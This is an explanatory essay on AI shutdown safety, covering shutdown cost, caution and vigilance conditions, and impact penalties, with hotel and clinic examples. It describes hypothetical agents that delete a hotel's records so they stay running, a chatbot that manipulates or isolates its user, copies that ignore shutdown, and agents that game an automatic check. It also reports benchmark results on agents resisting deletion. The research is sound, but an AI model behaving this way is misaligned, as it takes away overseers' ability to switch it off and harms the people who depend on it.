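# Penalizing AI agents for making themselves costly to shut down

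## Why the cost of shutting an agent down matters

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, often over many steps and with tools that change real records, machines or accounts. The people responsible for it need to be able to turn it off, and doing so can help even before anyone knows what has gone wrong. Much of the research on shutdown concerns agents that resist it, for instance by disabling the switch or deceiving the person in charge of it. But even an agent that obeys every order can stay on if its users have no good way to carry on without it, because shutting it down would hurt them and they may sensibly never order it. One possible remedy is a penalty in the agent's objective that grows with what people would lose by switching it off.

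*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a large-scale version of this worry, in which agents embed themselves in power grids, financial systems or users' personal lives, making it harder for people to deactivate them.

### The overseer's comparison

The overseer is the person or group entitled to decide whether to shut the agent down. A reasonable overseer compares how well people would fare from now on if the agent kept running (the *value with the agent*, V_on) with how well they would fare if the overseer shut it down now (the *fallback value*, V_off). The difference V_on − V_off is the *shutdown cost*. A reasonable overseer orders a shutdown only when this cost is negative, meaning that people would fare better if the agent were shut down.

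*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this comparison as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can carry out its plan at once, announce the plan and wait, or switch itself off. The human knows how much the plan is worth to them, but the robot does not. Switching off is worth 0. A rational human lets the plan go ahead if it is worth at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Suppose the robot gives equal odds to +6 and −4. Acting at once is then worth 1 on average, and waiting is worth 3, because the human blocks the bad case. So a robot that aims to benefit the human, but is unsure what would do so, does best by leaving the human able to switch it off. This result depends on the human being competent. The paper's counterexample is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

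In this game, switching the robot off is always worth 0. For a single round, that is only a choice of scale. Over a longer period, though, the robot may act before the human decides whether to switch it off, and a fixed value of 0 doesn't account for how those actions can change what switching it off is worth.

In the model in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), the agent first acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent responds. The human is *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever, given the available information, people can expect to be better off with the agent off. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent can keep the human vigilant, obey every request, and still avoid shutdown by "making itself indispensable to the human". They therefore add a condition, *caution*, which requires that shutting the agent down leave people, in expectation, no worse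 off than a neutral level.

An agent can increase the shutdown cost by raising V_on, which good service also does, or by lowering V_off.

### A small example, with the vocabulary it needs

The formal proposals use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. For example, an agent might run a small hotel's bookings. The hotel still has its old booking program, with usable records, and could go back to it.

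Each week, the hotel is in one *state* if the old program is usable and another if it isn't. In each state, the agent picks an *action*, either taking bookings as usual or spending the week moving every record into its own format and deleting the originals. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens, here 1 for a week of bookings and 0 for a week spent on the records or any week after shutdown.

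*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, next week's reward counts 0.9 times as much as this week's, the following week's counts 0.81 times as much, and so on. An endless run of weekly rewards of 1 therefore adds up to 10. The *value of a state* under a policy is the discounted total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. The *Q-value* of an action is the discounted total it can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards.

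Suppose the agent's licence fee has gone up, and the owner would do somewhat better with the old program. At the end of the week, the owner will compare V_on with V_off and decide whether to shut the agent down.

| Action this week | V_on | V_off | Shutdown cost | Owner's decision | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take bookings as usual | 6 | 8 | −2 | Shut the agent down | 1 |
| Move and delete the records | 6 | 2 | 4 | Keep it running | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

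An agent that maximizes its reward deletes the records if it gives enough weight to future rewards. This makes shutdown worse for the owner without improving the service. The agent has not interfered with an off switch or lied, and it would have stopped if the owner had asked. It gains from deleting when γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 1, which means a discount factor γ above one half. An agent that cared only about the present week would take the bookings instead.

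It is disputed whether real systems would behave like this one. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the best-known theorems show how hard it is to build competent agents that people can shut down before a catastrophe. For instance, one theorem treats every reward function that performs optimally in training as equally likely to result, which Thorstad finds at odds with how current systems generalize. Thorstad also warns that remedies for shutdown resistance can greatly reduce an agent's performance. Anyone proposing a penalty on shutdown cost has to answer this objection too.

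In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person gives a tool-using agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or pass its work to a replacement. In 26.4% of episodes, the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed. When the agent faced a restriction instead of deletion, the share of episodes in which such behaviour blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. This comparison varies what the agent would lose, so it does not show the effect of shutdown cost, which is what people would lose. The scenarios were also set up in advance, so they do not show whether agents make themselves costly to remove. Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by what the agent does, whatever its reason, so their results also count agents that stall to protect their task.

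### Subtracting a penalty for impact

Changing the hotel agent's incentive means changing its objective. The usual template comes from work on *impact measures*, which put a number on how much an agent changes the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, started from the observation that simple goals turn dangerous in the hands of a powerful AI: "filter spam", for example, is compatible with shutting down the whole internet. Listing every harm to avoid seemed hopeless to them. They proposed instead to discourage large changes of any kind, with the objective

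U = u − μR.

Here u is the ordinary goal, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is the *penalty weight*, which sets how much the penalty counts against the goal (other authors often write it λ). Armstrong and Levinstein give u an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. Without this limit, the AI could accept an enormous penalty in exchange for an even larger gain. R has no upper limit, so more impact always increases the penalty.

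An impact measure also needs a *baseline*, the state or course of events against which it compares the agent's actions. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never turns on. To define that world precisely, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the future given that the signal got through with the future given that it didn't.

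They suggest several ways to compute R. One tracks millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference between the two futures in the probability of any combination of readings. This difference can never exceed 1, so this version of R does have a limit, and μ has to be large enough to compensate. Another method takes a wide range of utility functions, meant to include everything people might care about, and measures how much learning that the AI is on changes the expected value of any of them.

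The second version comes close to what the hotel owner needs, but it compares the running agent with a world that never had one. Suppose the agent has deleted the old records and is taking bookings smoothly. Guests find rooms and the hotel earns roughly what it would have earned if it had never bought the agent, so R stays small unless the list of quantities includes the old records. Nobody would see the damage until the owner switched the agent off.

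Hence the proposal: let R be, or include, what people would lose if the overseer removed the agent.

In the hotel example, let R equal the shutdown cost when that cost is positive, and 0 otherwise. Taking bookings still scores 1, while deleting the records now scores 9 − 4μ, which is below 1 when μ exceeds 2. Because u is limited, the agent can never collect more than 10 in reward, so with μ set at 3, no action that creates a shutdown cost above about 3.3 can beat doing nothing. A drawback is that this R also penalizes an agent for being good at its job. If an agent is so good that V_on is 20, with the old program intact and V_off still at 8, its shutdown cost is 12, and R penalizes it three times as much as the agent that deleted the records.

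Choosing μ was easy in the example because every number was known. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a weight so heavy that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful, but they judge this not especially safe. The AI might stay idle through a million small reductions and then, at the next one, skip useful behaviour and become dangerous. There may be no safe range of weights, because the mere news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the later development of AI. Their main proposal for avoiding this problem is to exempt the desired effect from R, for example the content of a message that the AI sends. The exemption lets the AI be useful, but R then gives no protection against anything harmful in the message. Designers of a penalty on shutdown cost face a similar choice about whether to exempt the benefits of good service.

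### What exists so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have trained an agent with a penalty on shutdown cost itself, though the formal work is further along. Caution is an exact condition, but checking it requires the human's true utility function, and as Carey and Everitt note, anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximize it. They therefore point to general impact measures that don't require it. One is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Another penalizes effects on possible future tasks. Relative reachability, a related measure, penalizes making states harder to reach than they would be under the baseline. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds an AUP penalty into a scheme based on the off-switch game. All of these measures are proxies for shutdown cost,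 and how well they track it has to be checked case by case.

The closest work to this exact proposal is theoretical. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design a robot whose objective is human power, which is roughly how many different goals people could attain and how reliably. In one of their toy models, a person has power y with the robot's help and a smaller amount x without it, and the robot can enable or disable its own pause button. When x and y are both large, enabling the button scores higher than disabling it only if pγ(y − x) is less than 1, where p is the chance that the person presses pause at any given step and γ is the robot's discount factor. In a simulation with y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, the robot leaves the button enabled only if p is below about 1 in 11. The gap y − x is a shutdown cost measured in human power. A large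 shutdown cost can therefore make the overseer reluctant to shut the robot down, and may also lead a robot built to serve people's power to disable the button on their behalf.

As a correction, Heitzig and Potham suggest in an appendix that the robot's model of the world include a fixed chance, at every step, that the robot permanently stops working. Plans that leave people helpless without the robot would then score badly. This would affect the same quantity as a penalty, but by changing the robot's forecasts instead of subtracting a term. Heitzig and Potham report no experiments with this correction.

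Some experiments have studied questions related to what people lose when an agent is shut down. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost access to an AI after using it for 10 to 15 minutes did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never used it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes assistants trained to fill in only the predictable parts of a text or program, so that the person makes the important decisions. That training encourages human choice while the assistant is present, but doesn't account for what the person would lose if the assistant disappeared. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a mathematical model of an adviser that can gain by making a person rely on it.

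## What people lose when an agent is removed

In the hotel example, both the agent that deleted the records and the very good agent that left the old program intact had a positive shutdown cost. To tell them apart, the overseer needs a third value, the *never-deployed value* V_never, which is how well people would fare from now on if they had never used the agent. The literature has no settled terms for the three values or the gaps between them, so the names used here are new.

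Adding and subtracting V_never splits the shutdown cost into two parts:

V_on − V_off = (V_on − V_never) + (V_never − V_off).

The agent's *benefit*, V_on − V_never, is how much better off people are with the agent running than if they had never had it. The *fallback loss*, V_never − V_off, is how much worse off people are after a shutdown than if they had never had the agent. The two always add up to V_on − V_off, and either can be negative. All three values cover only the time from now on, so any good the agent did in the past counts only through its lasting effects.

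### One clinic, four cases

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to keep its patient records. If it had never bought the agent, its clerks would still keep the records, and people's welfare would be 100 on some common scale.

In case A, the clerks have left and only the agent can read the records. In case B, the clerks are still there and can read all the records, though they are a little out of practice. In case C, the agent has taught the clerks better ways of working, which they would keep if it were removed. In case D, the agent does something very valuable, such as catching dangerous drug combinations that everyone else misses, and the clinic could go back to exactly how it would have been if it had never had the agent.

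| Case | V_on | V_off | Benefit | Fallback loss | Shutdown cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clerks gone, records unreadable | 130 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| B: clerks and records kept | 130 | 98 | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| C: clerks taught | 130 | 120 | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| D: very large benefit, fallback intact | 500 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The agent's benefit is the same in A, B and C, and patients might notice no difference between them while the agent is running. The shutdown cost ranges from 70 to 10 only because the clinics would have different amounts left without the agent. In C the fallback loss is negative, since the clinic would be better off after a shutdown than if it had never bought the agent. A penalty on the whole shutdown cost would be largest in D, where the agent has damaged nothing, while a penalty on the fallback loss would apply almost entirely to A.

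### Why the overseer leaves the agent on in both A and D

The overseer can only choose between V_on and V_off. V_never doesn't affect the decision, because nobody can go back and not buy the agent. In A and D, people would be worse off after a shutdown, so a reasonable overseer doesn't order one. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition also doesn't depend on how people came to have so little to fall back on.

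The two cases lead to different outcomes when something goes wrong. Suppose the clinic discovers the agent is leaking patient files, which lowers V_on by 50 in every case. In B and C the overseer now shuts the agent down, since 80 is less than 98 or 120. In D the overseer keeps it, and people still do far better than if they had never had it. In A the overseer also keeps it, because 80 is more than 60, but people are now worse off than if the clinic had never bought the agent.

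A reasonable overseer keeps an agent until its benefit falls below minus the fallback loss. If the fallback loss is zero, the overseer removes the agent as soon as people would have been better off without it. But the overseer will keep an agent with a fallback loss of 40 even if it leaves people up to 40 worse off than if they had never used it. This is a good reason to worry about the fallback loss separately.

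It doesn't make D safe, though. The overseer in D would tolerate any fault that made people worse off by less than 400. In an example from Carey and Everitt, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power. Even a vigilant human may let such an agent continue, because people gain on balance.

### Whether withdrawing a benefit is a harm

If the overseer did shut down the agent in D, the patients would lose 400. It sounds odd to say that this does them no harm. Whether it harms them depends on what one compares their situation with, and philosophers have long argued about which comparison to use.

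On the most widely accepted account, an event harms a person if that person would have been better off overall without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They choose a *default action* and compare the person's actual utility U(actual) with what it would have been under the default, U(default). The harm is

max(0, U(default) − U(actual)),

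averaged over whatever is uncertain. For the clinic, suppose the actual outcome is that people used the agent and then lost it. With "keep running" as the default, the harm equals the shutdown cost whenever that is positive. With "never deployed" as the default, it equals the fallback loss whenever that is positive. (This treats each value as a single known number.)

The default is meant to separate harming someone from failing to benefit them. In a standard example, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob is worse off than if she had, but few people would say that she harmed him, because the natural default is that he gets no clubs. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the natural default is that he gets the clubs, so she harms him by keeping them.

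Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a *default utility* instead of a default action. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern say that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than some alternative and also falls below the default utility. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure the amount as

max(0, min(default utility, utility of the alternative) − actual utility).

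For a shutdown at the clinic, the actual utility is V_off and the alternative is V_on. If the default utility is V_never, which is 100, the harm from shutting down is 40 in A, 2 in B, and zero in C and D. If the default is V_on, the harm is 70 in A, 32 in B, 10 in C, and 400 in D. The philosophical question about D is therefore which default to use.

Neither group offers a general rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner. Beckers and colleagues tie it to what people can reasonably expect, so not tipping a waiter harms the waiter in the United States but not in a country where nobody expects tips. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses the default-utility definition as a starting point for writing safety specifications, and the default there also depends on context.

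There is a case for using V_on. Richens and colleagues point out that someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot has arguably harmed the winner, even though the winner never had the money before and is still rich. By the same reasoning, losing the benefits of the agent in D would harm the patients who now have them.

But a winner keeps a jackpot, whereas the benefit in D exists only while the agent keeps working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several attempts to make this difference precise. Frances Kamm argues that people have a weaker claim to what they have only through someone's current help than to what they have independently of it. Jeff McMahan argues that withdrawing protection from a person in danger merely allows harm if the person withdrawing it also provided it, and if the protection either needs continued effort or has not yet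 begun to work. An enemy who pulls away a firefighter's net while someone is falling towards it does harm, because the enemy did not provide the net.

On Kamm's view, the patients in D have a weaker claim to the 400, which depends on the agent's continuing work. The clinic in A has a stronger claim to its readable records and experienced clerks, which it had before the agent came. McMahan's test gives a similar answer if the clinic's owner, who provided the agent, switches it off. If an outside regulator switches it off, even the shutdown in D seems to count as doing harm under the test, unless the regulator acts on the owner's behalf. Other philosophers reject this division. Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett class every removal of a protective barrier as doing harm, while Samuel Rickless classes such removals as allowing harm.

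A designer can choose what to penalize without settling this dispute. V_never is the more useful default for a penalty on damage, because it separates the harm the agent has done from the benefit it provides. The patients still lose the 400, and the overseer is right to count that loss when deciding whether to shut the agent down.

Overseers may also feel the loss in D more strongly than its size warrants. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, respondents chose between plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One plan was chosen by 72% of respondents when they were told it would save 200 people, but by 22% when they were told that 400 people would die under it. An overseer who thinks of the shutdown in D as losing 400 may be more reluctant to carry it out than one who thinks of it as going back to 100.

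### What existing measures of harm leave out

Richens and colleagues propose that an agent maximize U − λh, where U is the user's utility, h is the harm and λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. This has the same form as Armstrong and Levinstein's impact penalty, and it has the same weakness when the default is "never deployed". In case A, people have 130 with the agent running and would have had 100 if it had never been deployed, so h is 0. A penalty has to count the fallback loss while the agent is still running, by estimating what would happen if it were shut down, even if it never is.

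The same limit applies to a measure already in use for systems that help experts make predictions. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) counts harm only where the expert would have been right without the system, and looks for settings that keep the average harm below a chosen bound. The measure compares people using the system with people who never had it, so it doesn't cover experts who lose the system after using it for years.

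Averages can also hide harm. Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive. The first kills nobody, but the second kills some patients who would have recovered untreated, and they make up 10% of all patients. The fallback loss of −20 in case C could likewise mean that everyone at the clinic gains a little, or that most gain a lot while a few patients suffer badly.

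Counting the people whom each option leaves worse off can rank the options in a circle, as Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show in *Counterfactual Harm*. In their invented example, at least half of tuberculosis patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. If one scores the six possible outcomes from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5.

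The circle arises because the count ignores how much better or worse off each person is, and because the default changes with every comparison. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead. V_on, V_off and V_never are expected utilities, so comparing them can't produce a circle, but they need a separate check on who bears the loss.

### Sudden and orderly shutdown

V_off depends on how the shutdown happens. In case A, an immediate shutdown leaves people at 60. Suppose the clinic could instead take six weeks to shut the agent down, while the agent converts the records to a readable format and the clinic hires new clerks. If this left people at 85, the fallback loss would be 15 instead of 40.

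However, the agent has to do the conversion, and if the clinic suspects it of corrupting the records, it may not want six more weeks of the agent's work. V_off is therefore the value of shutting the agent down *now*, and an orderly handover is a separate option that the overseer may not have. The difference of 25 between the two is what the clinic loses if it cannot trust the agent to help with its own replacement.

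### The first week and the fifth year

Carey and Everitt note that one can treat every moment of an agent's operation as a separate shutdown problem, with all its earlier decisions as background. V_off therefore has to be recalculated as time passes. In the first week, the clerks are still at their desks, and V_off is probably close to V_never. By the fifth year, the clinic could be in any of the four cases.

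V_never changes too, because the clinic would have changed even without the agent. Suppose that by the fifth year some of the clerks in case A would have retired anyway, and the clinic would have struggled to replace them, so that V_never has fallen to 85. The fallback loss is then 25. Comparing V_off with the clinic's value on the day the agent arrived would give 40, which would wrongly attribute the effect of the retirements to the agent.

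People also get used to what they have, and this can change which option harms them less. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient choosing between a medicine that keeps the illness stable, worth 0.5, and surgery that brings full health, worth 1, but kills with a small probability p. If harm is measured against a default of full health, the medicine does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery does less harm if p is below 0.5. If the patient has taken the medicine for years and 0.5 has become the default, the medicine does no harm and surgery does an expected harm of 0.5p, so the medicine does less harm.

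A default that follows habit in this way would turn the benefit in case D into a fallback loss after a few years, even if the clinic could still go back to 100 at any time. Keeping V_never as the default avoids this. If people have made changes they can't easily undo, such as closing the other clinic in town, V_off itself falls and the fallback loss rises, as it should.

### Substitutes

V_off should include the value of the best option people have once the agent is gone. Suppose the clinic in case A can rent another program that reads the agent's files, and that this would be worth 110 to people, minus 20 for the rent and the trouble of switching. V_off is then 90, and the fallback loss drops from 40 to 10. A substitute counts only if the reason for the shutdown doesn't rule it out too. If the clinic is removing its agent because of a flaw in the underlying model, a rival product built on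 the same model doesn't count, because it has the same flaw.

Accounting for substitutes also requires deciding what "never deployed" includes. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that if their AI failed to start, people would probably try turning it on again. If V_never included a later purchase of the same agent, it would apply to a clinic that has the agent after all.

Rival agents cause a subtler problem. Suppose that without this agent, the clinic would have bought a rival that drove out the clerks in the same way, and the rival's maker had then gone out of business. V_never would be 60, and the agent in case A would appear to have done no damage. Philosophers call this *preemption*. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. Alice still seems to have harmed Bob, even though he would have lost the clubs anyway. Richens and colleagues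 solve this by holding Eve's actual behaviour fixed, so that she steals nothing even if Alice doesn't. For the clinic, this means assuming that it bought no such rival in the past, which puts V_never back at 100.

From today onwards, though, both clinics should have the same choices. V_never describes a clinic that has had neither this agent nor a rival before today, but can buy whatever the clinic shutting down its agent can buy. In case D, if a rival worth 480 after all its costs is now on sale, V_off and V_never both rise to 480. The fallback loss is still 0, but the benefit and the shutdown cost both drop from 400 to 20.

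### Losses that fall on other people

All three values cover everyone the agent affects, but the overseer may care mainly about some of those people. Suppose removing the agent would cost the clinic's owner 20 but spare the patients a loss of 50. The net gain would be 30, so the shutdown cost is −30 and a reasonable overseer would shut the agent down. An owner who counts only the clinic's own accounts would keep it. An agent could therefore stay on by making its removal costly to the owner alone, and a penalty based on everyone's losses might not capture this. Such an owner could also make the opposite mistake and shut down an agent that costs the clinic a little but serves its patients well.

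How the loss is spread also matters. The fallback loss of 2 in case B could be a slight delay for every patient or a missing allergy record for one. Beckers and colleagues consider policies that do one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Most people would object more strongly if all 1,000 came from one poor minority than if they were picked by chance. Beckers and colleagues propose listing in advance the groups that a policy must not single out. They then total everyone's harm and add a fixed penalty if the average harm to any listed group exceeds the population average by more than a set amount. For the clinic, the list might include patients with rare conditions, who would be in the most danger if nobody could read their records.

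## A condition that shutdown must never leave people worse off

One way to stop an agent from damaging people's alternatives is to set a minimum for the fallback value V_off and rule out every policy that would take it below that minimum. Carey and Everitt's caution condition does this. It is one of three conditions that together guarantee people an acceptable outcome on average.

### The shutdown problem

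Carey and Everitt define the conditions in a model with five steps:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

D₁ is what the agent does before the human makes a request. H is that request, where H = 0 means "shut down" and H = 1 means "carry on". D₂ is the agent's response. S records whether the agent and any other agents it has created actually shut down (S = 0). U is the human's utility, or how well things turn out for them. D₂ and S are separate because an agent may choose to obey and still fail to shut down, for instance if it has already created copies that ignore the request.

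Their example is a highly competent chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. The person either values the conversation (l = 1) or would rather stop (l = 0), with equal odds. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the person (m = 1) or not (m = 0). A person left alone asks for what they want, and a manipulated person asks for the opposite. In symbols h = m ⊕ l, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The chatbot then keeps running or shuts down, and the person's utility is

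u = s(2l − 1).

This is 0 if the chatbot shuts down, 1 if it keeps talking to someone who values the conversation, and −1 if it keeps talking to someone who doesn't. The formulas give these results for four possible policies:

| Chatbot's policy | Person values talking | Person wants to stop | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey: don't manipulate, do as asked | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate, then do as asked | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
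| Manipulate-invert: manipulate, then do the opposite of what the person asks | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Keep talking whatever the person asks | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Carey and Everitt call a policy *beneficial* if the average utility is at least 0, the level the modeller regards as neutral. Three of the four policies are beneficial, including the one that ignores every request, so a policy can be beneficial without giving the person any control.

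### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent is *obedient* if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The term do(H = 0) sets the human's request to "shut down", regardless of what the human would otherwise have asked. An obedient agent must therefore shut down even if the human was unlikely to make that request. Manipulate-invert fails this test, although it gives people what they want.

The human is *vigilant* if

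E[U | what the human knows] < E[U_{S=0} | what the human knows] implies H = 0.

E is the expected value, and U_{S=0} is the utility people would get if the agent shut down at this point, given everything it did at D₁. A vigilant human lets the agent continue only if, judging by what the human knows, V_on is at least as high as V_off. A human who always requests shutdown is also vigilant, but gets no use out of the agent. With better information about the agent's plans, the human can stay vigilant while requesting shutdown less often.

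The agent must act so that the human is vigilant with probability 1. Nobody has worked out how to ensure this. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) lists it as an open problem, in particular how to give an AI system an incentive to tell the overseer everything they need to know.

An agent is *cautious* if

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Carey and Everitt added caution to deal with agents that make themselves indispensable. A small change to the chatbot example shows why the other two conditions aren't enough. Suppose that at D₁ the chatbot can talk the person into dropping their friends, which lowers their utility by 1 if the chatbot keeps running and by 3 if it shuts down. Running is now worth 0 to a person who values the conversation and −2 to one who doesn't, while shutdown is worth −3 to both. The chatbot would obey a request to stop, but neither person makes one, and both are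 right not to, because they would be lonelier without it. The average utility is −1, which is worse than under any of the four policies in the table. Caution rules this chatbot out because the utility of shutdown, −3, is below 0.

A policy that meets all three conditions is *shutdown instructable*. Shutdown instructability depends on the human as well as the agent, since a chatbot that keeps one person vigilant might fail with someone who pays less attention. It is defined by the agent's behavior and its consequences, so testers don't need to know what the agent intends or how it works inside.

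### Why the three conditions guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt's proof sorts the situations the human might face into two groups, according to what the human knows in each.

The first group contains the situations where a vigilant human has to request shutdown. Because the human is vigilant, they make the request, and because the agent is obedient, it shuts down. People then get what shutdown gives them, so E[U] equals E[U_{S=0}] in these situations.

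In all other situations, what the agent will do has at least as high an expected utility as shutdown, because otherwise the situation would be in the first group.

So people never do worse than they would under shutdown, as far as the human can tell at the time. Averaging over all the situations gives

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

The first inequality follows from obedience and vigilance, and the second from caution. The proof also assumes that the agent's response at D₂ can't affect what the human knew or asked for earlier. The respect-obey chatbot satisfies both inequalities, since 1/2 ≥ 0 ≥ 0. The chatbot that isolates people satisfies the first, since −1 ≥ −3, but fails the second, since −3 < 0. The person's control over the switch guarantees only that they do no worse than they would under shutdown, and this chatbot has made shutdown terrible for them.

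The result is more useful if zero is set at the never-deployed value V_never, because it then guarantees that people do at least as well, on average, as if they had never used the agent. However, the proof assumes caution and doesn't show how to achieve it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses the same result and also assumes that caution holds "by design".

### Non-obstruction leaves the loophole open

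Under manipulate-invert, the agent does what people want but ignores what they ask for. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Such an agent would be useful where nobody can supervise it constantly. If it is also cautious, the guarantee of E[U] ≥ 0 still holds.

But its usefulness depends on the agent's being right about what people want. If the person came to care only about being obeyed, manipulate-invert would score −1, against 0 for shutdown. Carey and Everitt therefore use a further test of control, *non-obstruction*, which they adapt from an earlier proposal. One lists various ways in which the human's values might change, and how the human would behave after each change. An agent is non-obstructive if, for every change on the list,

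E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].

They prove that an agent is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that doesn't itself make the human less vigilant. One direction follows from the first inequality in the proof above. The other holds because even if an agent disobeys only once in a million requests, some possible human would hate being disobeyed enough to make the agent worse than shutdown. The same argument works for rare lapses in vigilance. Both conditions therefore require a probability of exactly 1, which is very demanding for any real system.

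This theorem does not involve caution. Non-obstruction compares the agent with shutdown, so an agent can satisfy it either by doing better or by making shutdown worse. With the original values, the chatbot that isolates people does better than shutdown by 2 (−1 against −3), while respect-obey does better by only 1/2, so choosing between them by this margin would wrongly favor the chatbot that isolates people.

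### A constraint instead of a penalty

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that builds the three conditions directly into the choice of policy. Among all policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious, it picks the one with the highest expected task reward:

maximize E[R] subject to P(human is vigilant) = 1, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1 and E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

The task reward R can be an imperfect measure of what people want. If at least one policy meets all three conditions, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable policy by definition.

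Unlike a constraint, a penalty lets the agent trade damage against reward. In case A from the clinic example, where the clerks have left and only the agent can read the records, V_off is 40 below V_never. A penalty of twice this shortfall would take 80 from the agent's reward, so the agent would still drive out the clerks if that brought in 100 more in task reward. The constraint would rule this out however large the task reward, and it doesn't require the designer to choose a penalty weight.

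A constraint also has disadvantages. Suppose an accident has already lowered V_off to 60, and the agent could raise it to at most 90. No policy then meets the constraint, so the algorithm has none to select, whereas a penalty would still favour the policy that reaches 90. A constraint is also sensitive to small errors near the limit, because it forbids a V_off of 99 but allows one of 100.

Older methods for making agents accept shutdown mostly assume caution. One of them, *utility indifference*, compensates the agent for the reward it would lose by shutting down, so that it plans as if nobody will ever ask it to. The hotel agent would then have no reason to delete the old booking records to avoid shutdown, because taking bookings as usual would be worth 10 and deleting the records only 9. But suppose the agent's own format made it faster, so that every week after the deletion brought in 1.2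 instead of 1. Deleting would then be worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and the agent would delete the records to work faster. The owner would be just as badly off after a shutdown. Carey and Everitt's guarantee for utility indifference therefore assumes that every policy available to the agent is already cautious.

A designer can also build caution into the definition of shutdown. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) represent shutdown as a set of "safe" states that the agent can't leave after entering. The designer chooses these states and can include only those where the agent has shut down harmlessly. Gunter and colleagues then ask whether an agent that reaches a safe state in testing will still do so in a slightly different environment. They prove that if every nearly optimal policy reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps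 on average, policies even closer to optimal will take fewer than N + 1 steps on average in a sufficiently similar environment. The exception is policies that "play dead" by going to a state that closely resembles a safe one but isn't.

As they point out, their definition covers only caution. An agent could resist shutdown for a while, or improperly influence the decision, and still count as safe if it shut down later. The designer also has to know which shutdowns are harmless.

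### Caution depends on human values

The definitions of vigilance and caution both use the human's true utility function, and designers who had that function would hardly need an agent that takes instructions. Carey and Everitt also point out that their own algorithm needs the correct function as an input, so it would fail if the designers got the function wrong. People want to be able to shut an agent down partly to guard against that error.

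Designers may need to know much less than the true function. To check caution, they only have to compare how people would fare after a shutdown with a chosen minimum. The clinic's owner can tell that unreadable records would be a disaster without being able to rank every possible future. The owner could also estimate V_off pessimistically, so that any policy that passes on the estimate would also pass on the true value. But an agent under pressure to pass might find ways to raise the estimate without raising V_off, for example by exporting the records in a format that passes an automatic check but that no clerk can use.

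Carey and Everitt suggest two substitutes for caution, attainable utility preservation and future-task penalties. Both encourage actions with small or reversible effects, but we don't yet know when such methods come close enough to caution to be safe.

Like caution, these methods depend on what would happen if the agent acted differently, so Carey and Everitt expect agents to need causal models of their surroundings. Carey later noted that most leading AI systems didn't use such models. Even an agent that has this causal knowledge may store it across millions of numerical weights, where its designers can't easily read or change it.

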